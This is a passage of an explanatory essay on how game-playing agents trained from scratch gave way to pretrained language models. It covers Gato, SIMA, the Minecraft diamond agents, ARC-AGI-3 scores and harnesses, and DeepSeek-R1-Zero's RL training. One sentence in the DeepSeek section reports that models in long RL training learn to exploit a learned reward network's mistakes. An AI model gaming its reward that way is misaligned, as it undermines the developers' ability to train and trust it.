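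These tests used tasks Gato had trained on, and by default it was first shown a successful demonstration. They show that one network can learn many skills, but not that learning one skill helped with another. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing a network across tasks. The Adaptive Agent was more impressive at learning unfamiliar tasks, though only inside XLand.

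Reed and colleagues cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" to support training a single sequence model on all kinds of data. Three years earlier, people had read the essay as a case for learning from scratch.

### The case against starting over

In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues questioned the usual practice of training every new agent from scratch. They pointed out that the builders of the largest RL systems could almost never do this. OpenAI, for example, had relied on "surgery" to keep its Dota agent in training for ten months, and repeating AlphaStar's training would have cost several million dollars. Even training on the standard set of some 50 Atari games, with five runs of each, took more than 1,000 GPU-days, which excluded most university groups.

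Their alternative was to start a new agent from an old one, even if the two had different networks or learning algorithms. The new agent, or student, trains on a loss with two parts:

L = L_TD − λ Σ π_T(a) ln π(a)

L_TD is the usual error in the student's predictions of future reward. The other part has the same form as the policy term in AlphaZero's loss, except that the target probabilities π_T come from the old agent, or teacher, rather than from a search. The weight λ shrinks to zero during training, so the student copies its teacher at first and can later surpass it.

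On ten Atari games, the teacher had trained for 400 million frames, which took a week on one GPU. The student overtook it within 10 million frames. None of the five existing methods the team tried did so. This approach saves training only for someone who already has a teacher.

A harder test used a simulator of balloons that steer through the stratosphere by changing altitude to catch different winds. The teacher had trained for 40 days on a larger system. No agent trained from scratch for 10 to 12 hours matched it, but with the teacher's help one design matched it and another did better. Training the teacher further worked best, probably because it had already practised over a wider region.

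This proposal abandons the random start but doesn't require human data, because the student can learn from a teacher that was itself trained without any. DeepMind's XLand teams had used distillation in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues compared their workflow with that of language researchers, who almost always build on an existing model like GPT-3 instead of retraining one. But RL had no agent as broad as GPT-3 for everyone to start from, so researchers who wanted a broad starting point used a model pretrained on human data.

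### SIMA and SIMA 2

DeepMind's SIMA, introduced in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), took a very different approach from the earlier XLand work. The agent received the screen image and an English instruction, such as "chop down a tree", and responded with keystrokes and mouse movements. It learned by imitating recordings of people playing in commercial games and research simulators, sometimes with one person instructing another. It also used pretrained vision models.

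SIMA could carry out several hundred short skills, most of which took about ten seconds. An agent trained on many games did better on a given game than one trained on that game alone, the kind of transfer that was hard to find in Gato. SIMA was still well below human level. In the space-exploration game *No Man's Sky*, it completed 34% of the test tasks, compared with 60% for people.

DeepMind built the next version, SIMA 2, on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. It trained the agent on human play together with descriptions written by Gemini. SIMA 2 could discuss its goal with the user, follow instructions with several steps, and act in games it had not trained on. DeepMind reported that it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA but had a short memory and struggled with long tasks.

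SIMA 2 also brought back some ideas from open-ended learning. After the stage based on human play, Gemini could propose new tasks and score the agent's attempts, and the agent then trained on its own experience. Unlike XLand's hand-written checks, Gemini could judge goals stated in ordinary English. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) lists as co-authors Jeff Clune, who had proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, and Satinder Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*. At least some advocates of learning in rich worlds were therefore still working on it, but now with agents built on pretrained models instead of untrained networks.

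### Four ways to find a diamond in Minecraft

*Minecraft* is useful for comparing these approaches because several teams pursued nearly the same goal in it. Players gather materials in a procedurally generated world and make tools from them. To mine a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone, make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep underground. A player acting at random will almost never complete the sequence.

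OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (2022), or VPT, trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft. Most online videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the team paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged their actions, and trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This network labelled 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to play by imitating it. The team then improved this second network with RL, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The same RL starting from random parameters earned almost no reward. As with AlphaStar, the team had to penalise the agent for moving too far from its imitation policy. The lead author, Bowen Baker, had led the hide-and-seek project three years before, and Clune was again a co-author.

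*Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, used GPT-4 without training a network. The model received a text description of the player's surroundings, chose a goal and wrote a short program to achieve it. If the program failed, the model received the error and tried again. Voyager stored working programs in a library for later use.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2025, learned from scratch. Like MuZero, it learned a model of its environment, but its model was trained to reconstruct what the agent saw, and the policy trained on sequences that the model generated. In Minecraft, the agent earned one point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. It was the first to find diamonds without human data or a hand-made curriculum, and it used the same settings as in well over a hundred other tasks.

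With Dreamer 4 (2025), Hafner and colleagues turned to human recordings. They trained a much larger world model on the videos and logged actions from OpenAI's contractors, then did the RL entirely inside that model. The agent didn't play the real game until its final test.

| System | Data from people | Interface | Practice in the game | Furthest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours of online video, plus about 2,000 hours with logged actions | Screen, mouse and keyboard | About 1.4 million ten-minute games of RL | Diamond pickaxe, in 2.5% of ten-minute games |
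| Voyager | GPT-4's training text | Text in, program code out | Up to 160 rounds of writing and running code | Diamond tool, in one of three runs |
| DreamerV3 | None | Low-resolution screen and inventory; single commands for crafting | 100 million steps, about 58 days of play | Diamond, at least once in every run |
| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours of video with logged actions | Screen, mouse and keyboard | None before testing | Diamond, in 0.7% of one-hour games |

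The last column isn't a fair ranking of the four, because they played under different conditions. VPT had to craft by dragging items around a grid with the mouse, while DreamerV3 could craft a pickaxe with one command. Blocks were also set to break faster for DreamerV3, because an agent that still acts partly at random has trouble holding down a button for long enough. Voyager's code could call ready-made functions for walking to a place or mining a block, so it skipped the problems of seeing and moving that took up most of the other agents' training. The success figures also measure different things. "At least once in a run" is a much easier standard than a percentage of games, and a one-hour game gives an agent more time than a ten-minute one.

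DreamerV3 showed that an agent can get through such a long sequence without human examples. It used far less practice than VPT's RL stage, which took more than 25 years of play. But it had an easier interface, and a person had in effect told it the route by setting a reward at every milestone. Human data seems to have been most valuable where practice in the real environment was difficult or impossible, as it usually is with physical robots.

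### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

GPT-4's training data presumably included many guides to finding diamonds. A better test of general ability would use games that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and contests meant to measure progress towards general AI, designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as such a test.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and must work out even what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they change only when the player acts. This is close to what the Adaptive Agent faced in XLand, except that it had a stated goal and had trained on billions of similar tasks.

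An AI scores (h/a)² on a level, where h is the number of actions people typically take to finish it and a is the number the AI takes. It gets a small bonus for using fewer actions than people. An AI that takes 20 actions when people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the opening tutorial is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each one, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

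A preview contest in 2025 let small learning agents compete with language models on three hidden games. Entries ranked by the number of levels they completed, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), with the number of actions only as a tiebreaker. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results:

| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Efficiency score |
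|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network trained by RL | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states, plus a small value network | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a special-purpose programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
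| Play Zero Agent | Random play plus a language model that watched video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model; often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose learned during play which actions would change the screen. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it discovered what was clickable. Learning from scratch in this way clearly beat the language models on levels completed, though Fluxonian would have come second on efficiency. The small agents won mainly by trying a great many actions, and the organisers admitted that some preview games had been too easy to solve by brute force. Only eight entries were tested and one of them crashed, so the contest provides little evidence about the limits of either method.

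For the full test, the foundation rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. The best frontier model in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent that solved only the tutorials, but as efficiently as people, would have scored several percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next releases, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

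Yet contestants were already switching to language models. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its June milestone prizes to three entries, all of which ran open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download). First place went to Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose. Its new agent used a 27-billion-parameter model that wrote and ran Python code to investigate each game, and the team found that its hand-built tools made the agent perform worse. The other two winners started from a language-model template supplied by the organisers, which probably encouraged the trend.

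Then in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a game and determines, among other things, what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, explains why the harness matters. These models reason privately before each action, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and the model's brief notes. When the history grew too long, it dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

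The foundation now reports scores for both conditions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. The standard result is therefore the one that should be compared with March's 0.50%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The higher figure is still meaningful, because a person taking the test can remember their own thoughts, and a model in ordinary use usually can too.

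With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra tracked objects and plans in its notes using a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played. This suggests that skills learned from human text and code can help even in a game without words, although RL after pretraining may also have contributed a great deal.

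There is still some doubt about how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. Keeping the games secret prevents memorisation, but it can't stop a company from generating thousands of similar ones. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is a general AI.

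### What OpenAI and DeepMind did with their teams

OpenAI retired its Dota agent from competition in April 2019, a year before GPT-3, after the agent had beaten the reigning world champions and the project had achieved its aim. The end of OpenAI's robotics research is better evidence of a move away from learning from scratch. The robotics team had trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. In July 2021 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, following a decision made the previous October. A spokesperson said other approaches, such as RL with human feedback, were producing faster progress. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, said they had expected to get very far with self-generated data and RL, but he now thought pretraining was a far cheaper way to make a model more intelligent. OpenAI later returned to robotics.

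DeepMind changed course later, mainly by reorganising. In early 2023 it closed its Edmonton office, which Sutton had helped lead, as part of wider cost-cutting at Google's parent company. That April, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and announced that their first joint project would be a series of large multimodal models, which became Gemini. A year later Google moved more of its model-building teams into the merged laboratory, and in October 2024 it added the Gemini app team. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, told *Wired* in 2023 that Gemini would combine the strengths of systems like AlphaGo with the language abilities of large models. DeepMind had once hoped RL would produce general intelligence by itself, but Hassabis was now presenting it as something to add to a language model.

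## Why did learning from scratch lose ground?

Researchers have given several reasons why language models overtook agents trained from scratch: rewards are hard to find by chance, the agents start without prior knowledge, each reward carries little information, and worlds to train agents in are expensive to build. These explanations overlap, and some have much better evidence than others. Extra computation doesn't explain the change, since AlphaStar may have used about as much as GPT-3.

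### The arithmetic of exploration

Suppose a game gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, and each choice has 10 possible actions, one of which is correct. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/10)²⁰, so it needs about 10²⁰ attempts on average to get its first reward. At a million attempts per second, that would take about three million years. Until then every attempt scores 0, which gives the agent no basis for choosing one action over another.

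If the player instead starts with a prior that assigns a probability of one half to each correct choice, its chance of success on each attempt is (1/2)²⁰. It then needs about a million attempts, which take one second on the same simulator. Making each choice five times as likely to be right cuts the search by a factor of 5²⁰, or nearly 10¹⁴.

Most real tasks are easier than this. Many different sequences may work, and a player can often undo a mistake. A designer can also reward each correct choice as it happens. The random player then needs about 10 tries per choice, or 200 in total, provided it remembers what worked. DreamerV3's milestones in Minecraft worked in a similar way. But a designer has to know the steps to a goal before setting milestones, and those steps are much harder to identify for general intelligence than for mining a diamond.

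Exploration is the best-supported explanation, because the AlphaStar and VPT teams both found that RL failed from a random start and succeeded after imitation of human play. These experiments show that human data solved an exploration problem in two large games, but they don't rule out other solutions.

### What people know before they start playing

People can solve a game like this quickly because they don't explore at random. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this depends on what players already know. They built a platform game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and enemies. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, reward and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 players online, who were told nothing about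 the goal and could play only once.

| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead: enemies look like coins, and spikes like ice cream | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
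| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide which places contain objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues about objects removed together | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The decoys hurt players' performance more than the plain blocks did, which suggests that knowing what a key is for matters less than the more basic habit of investigating whatever stands out. In the last version, people moved almost at random. Many gave up, and the team had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing.

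This game was too large for the RL agents of the time, so the team tested them on a smaller one. People finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. With unfamiliar textures, they took about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A3C, a standard RL algorithm, had not come close to solving it after 10 million steps. An agent with an added reward for curiosity solved it in about 4 million actions, and the unfamiliar textures made little difference. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in prior that similar patterns mean similar things.

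Prior knowledge clearly helps people, but it may not account for the whole gap. At about 3,000 actions a minute, 20 minutes of play is about 60,000 actions. Even without the visual clues, people solved the large game with less than a fiftieth of the actions the agent needed for the small one. They still knew that things fall and that games have goals, but they may also learn better from each attempt, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

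Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward. Training on human games may have handicapped AlphaGo Master in the same way.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that animals, which seem to learn from experience without any text, don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Evolution built that ability in, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Patel objected that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, too little to specify the connections in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning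 rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely accepted this. He thinks pretraining provides both knowledge and a way of learning, and that models might do better with less of the knowledge.

Human text may not be the only source of the ability to learn. Training only in simulated worlds gave the Adaptive Agent a way to learn new tasks, though nobody has shown that it works outside XLand. Text has the practical advantage of supplying knowledge as well.

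### How much can one reward teach?

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in a 2016 talk. Learning to predict raw data was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. His reason was the amount of information involved. A reward provides a few bits once in a while, and predicting the next frames of a video provides millions. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

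Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more detailed version of this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 tokens, so it could learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text. A partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most 1 bit from a whole attempt, which is 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. On tasks that take a million tokens, RL provides about a million times less information per token than training on text.

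Ord was writing about RL on language models, but the same reasoning applies to a game agent that learns only whether it won. It is worse for an agent that rarely wins. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared a learner that is told the right answer with one that finds out only whether its guess was right. If p is the chance of a correct guess, the right answer provides −log₂ p bits. The verdict on a guess provides, on average,

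H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of a correct guess | Told the right answer | Told only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A beginner almost always fails, so it learns almost nothing from another failure. This is the exploration problem expressed in different units, so the two are not independent causes. The formula also explains why self-play was so useful, because an agent that wins half its games gets the most information a win-or-lose result can carry.

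(For chances above one half, Patel's formulas put RL ahead. Readers' comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that this can't be right, because somebody who learns the correct answer also learns whether their guess was correct.)

This count omits much of the information that AlphaZero and DreamerV3 learned from without human data. A chess game has three possible results, worth at most 1.6 bits, so the results of AlphaZero's 44 million games provided about 70 million bits. At 3 bits per token, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens provided about 900 billion. But AlphaZero's network also learned to match the search's probabilities at every move, and one reader estimated that such targets gave AlphaGo hundreds of bits per game. DreamerV3 also had plenty of information, because its model learned to reconstruct every image it saw.

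The shortage of information therefore comes from training on a rare final reward, which is only one way to learn from scratch. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) gives this narrower claim good theoretical support by proving, for a simple artificial task, that a final reward alone leaves almost no signal about which inputs matter. The advantage of text must also lie partly in its subject matter. A video of XLand contains millions of bits too, but a model that predicted it perfectly would learn only about coloured shapes.

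Counting bits also exaggerates the practical difference. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a model needs 10 to 100 times fewer training steps when it learns from a target at every token than when it learns from a single final reward. That saving is large, but much smaller than the factor of thousands you would expect from the number of tokens. One reason may be that many targets carry nearly the same information. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the number of tokens can greatly overstate the amount of reusable signal.

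Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but usually not to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. A July 2026 blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, bases its reply mainly on this difference in value. RL can greatly improve a pretrained model in as few as ten training steps, which the number of bits alone cannot explain. According to the post, this happens because a reward's few bits all concern the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it.

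Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports an experiment consistent with this explanation. The researchers used RL to train a model with 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems. They used 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits of information. Training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training the whole model. Apparently, a pretrained model needs only a small correction, which relatively few bits can specify.

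An agent that starts from random parameters needs far more than a correction, since it has to learn to see and move as well as to win. The July post argues that this also explains why larger networks helped language models so much more than game agents, which received too little information to use the extra capacity. The author calls the theory speculative, and the Adaptive Agent supports only part of it. Its larger network outperformed a smaller one only after learning from the smaller one, which gave it a target at every step. So larger networks could help without any human data.

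Ord thinks RL can take a narrow skill far beyond human level, but that general ability comes from the enormous range of subjects in text. He cites DeepMind's Atari work, in which researchers hoped that training on one game would help with others but found that it usually interfered. XLand is a partial counterexample because broad practice there helped with new tasks, though only ones built from familiar parts.

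### Worlds that were expensive to build and hard to sell

If agents can learn only from their simulated environment, the obvious way to teach them more is to build a richer one. A simulated office for training an accountant, for example, would need working software, plausible invoices, suppliers who dispute a bill and a manager who forgets to mention something important. Developers would have to program each of these people or use a model trained on human behaviour, in which case the agent would no longer be learning without human data. They would also have to write code to judge whether the accounts were good.

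Even without people, the work of writing rules for how objects interact grows quickly. A world with 100 kinds of object has 4,950 pairs that might interact. The Adaptive Agent's designers avoided this work by generating the rules at random, but those rules were useless outside its simulated world.

Shunyu Yao, who worked on agents built from language models, described the dilemma of choosing a test environment in slides titled *Language Agents*. The environment should be practical, so that success leads to useful agents, and scalable, so that data and rewards are easy to collect. Games are scalable but seldom practical, while work with people or in the physical world is practical but hard to scale. Yao saw the digital world, including the internet, as a third option.

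Some supporters of learning from experience are just as critical of simulators. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent should keep learning from its own experience.

Language models could also earn money while they were still far from general AI. OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3 because a model that writes passable text is already useful. Nobody would pay for an XLand agent that could put purple cubes near yellow spheres, even if its successors might one day have been valuable. This difference probably affected how much funding each approach attracted, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google funded DeepMind's research for years without getting a product from XLand, so the lack of a buyer didn't stop the work. It would have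 mattered more once companies could spend the same money on language models and earn some of it back.

Environments are still expensive. A June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year from expert-written data and RL environments for language models, with at least hundreds of experts contributing to each skill. Companies now pay for these environments because a pretrained model can make use of them. An untrained agent in the same environments would seldom have earned a reward, however well built they were. This suggests that expense alone does not explain why learning from scratch declined.

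### What the insiders remember

In 2016, most of Karpathy's colleagues at OpenAI were training agents on games, which he now calls "a misstep". He told Patel that he had always been suspicious of games because he couldn't see how they would lead to something like an accountant. His own project, part of OpenAI's Universe, was an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It also failed. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward on a web page, and he now thinks the project was "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". Today's computer-using agents do the same job but start from a language model.

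Karpathy's agent did poorly at using web pages, a practical task, which suggests that the trouble with games was more than that nobody needed the skill. He attributes the result to the agent's lack of the representations that a network acquires in pretraining, which is consistent with the results from StarCraft and Minecraft.

Yao, who was at OpenAI when he published *The Second Half* in April 2025, gives a similar account. He writes that RL has three components: the algorithm, the environment and the priors. For a long time, researchers worked mostly on the algorithm. The recipe that finally worked combined language pretraining, large amounts of data and computation, and letting an agent reason as well as act. In a Chinese translation of the essay, he adds that the field took several major detours first, and that even a year earlier most researchers would have laughed at the idea of one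 method for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and using a computer.

Both men gave their accounts after they knew how things had turned out, and both had worked at the company that gained most from the change. If most researchers would have laughed in 2024, it can't have been obvious in 2016 that games were a mistake.

Some of these explanations predate GPT-3. LeCun gave his talk four years before it, and Dubey and colleagues recommended in 2018 that RL researchers stop starting every agent from nothing. Neither predicted that text would be the solution. LeCun's example was video, and Dubey's team suggested building in knowledge directly or having agents accumulate it over many tasks. Ord's calculation and the argument about customers came later, and nobody has tested either by experiment.

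Calling the years spent on games a "misstep" may also be too harsh. OpenAI trained its Dota agent with an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and a few years later used the same algorithm to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

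## Is reinforcement learning on language models a return to learning from scratch?

In InstructGPT, RL was a short last stage that made a language model more helpful. OpenAI gave it a much larger role in o1, a 2024 model that learned by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI published little about the training, but in January 2025 DeepSeek described a similar method in detail. Its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from its own attempts at problems that a program could grade, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. Unlike AlphaZero, it started from a network already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

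### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes the procedure. The model received a question, then wrote its reasoning and its answer. A program compared the answer with the known solution or ran the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a separate reward for using the right format, but none for its reasoning. The team avoided using a second network to score responses because models in long RL training learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

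The update rule is called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also trains a value network to estimate how well an attempt should go. For a language model, this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets an *advantage* that depends on how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

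A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the model writes four answers and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers a little more probable and those of the wrong answers a little less probable. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

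That last case shows why the starting point matters. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in about 93% of groups of 16 attempts. A network with random parameters would write gibberish, so every group would score 0.

The full rule also limits how much one update can change an answer's probability and adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. A similar penalty kept AlphaStar close to human play. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could keep moving away from its starting point.

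The team trained the model for 10,400 steps on about 5.3 million answers, generated in groups of 16. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question repeatedly and the team took the most common answer. The model's answers also became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000. The team doubled the maximum answer length around then, which may have contributed.

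The team had removed test questions from the training text but couldn't rule out paraphrases. But memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition that was held after the team had finished collecting text.

### What "Zero" means

The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero means only that DeepSeek skipped the stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. The base model was trained on web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledges that these included a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, and that some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

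People also wrote most of the questions used in DeepSeek's RL. The maths problems came from exams and competitions, and the programming tasks included 8,000 bugs from real projects on GitHub. Some of the logic puzzles were computer-generated.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, which people had helped to write and check, and later a much larger set of examples. The extra human guidance seems to have improved the model's ability to follow instructions more than its mathematics. After further RL, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, but 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%.

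### Does RL teach a model anything new?

An improvement from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned new ways to solve problems. It could also mean that the model already knew how to solve them but seldom managed it on the first attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving each model many attempts. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

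1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Such a model can be said to have the ability to solve it, even if it is too unreliable to be useful.

The team used mathematics, programming and questions about images to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows this for one 7-billion-parameter model.

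| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning solved a wider range of problems than its base model.

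These results are good evidence about short RL runs on fairly small models. The run in the table produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would change the outcome. Researchers at Nvidia soon argued that it would. They reported that training for much longer with their method, ProRL, let a small model solve problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

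*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) questions whether a model's score over 256 attempts is a good measure of new abilities. RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. Continued training on problems a model can already solve makes its answers more alike, which lowers this score and can hide new abilities. The researchers therefore followed only the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during RL. When they restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model beat its base even at 256 attempts.

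But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail that many times in a row 77% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the most useful explanation I know of for how RL can raise such small chances. It starts from the fact that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13 attempts. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

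*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this account with experiments that controlled all of the models' training data. RL raised the score over 128 attempts by up to 42% when the tasks were slightly harder than those in pretraining. It brought no such gain when pretraining had already covered the tasks or when the tasks were much too hard.

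Some evidence still supports the sceptics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed a model's answers to arithmetic problems but not its internal representation of reasoning errors. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal proof that algorithms of this family make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

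That proof shows little, though, about whether RL can teach something new. An untrained AlphaZero network gives some probability to every legal move, so in principle it could play any of the games it will later win, even though it hasn't yet learned chess. The relevant measure is how likely the starting model is to succeed in a realistic number of attempts, and over what range of problems. The evidence from 2026 suggests that RL mainly makes existing skills more reliable, and that this sometimes lets a model combine them in ways it couldn't before. It remains unclear whether RL can teach a language model a wholly new skill.

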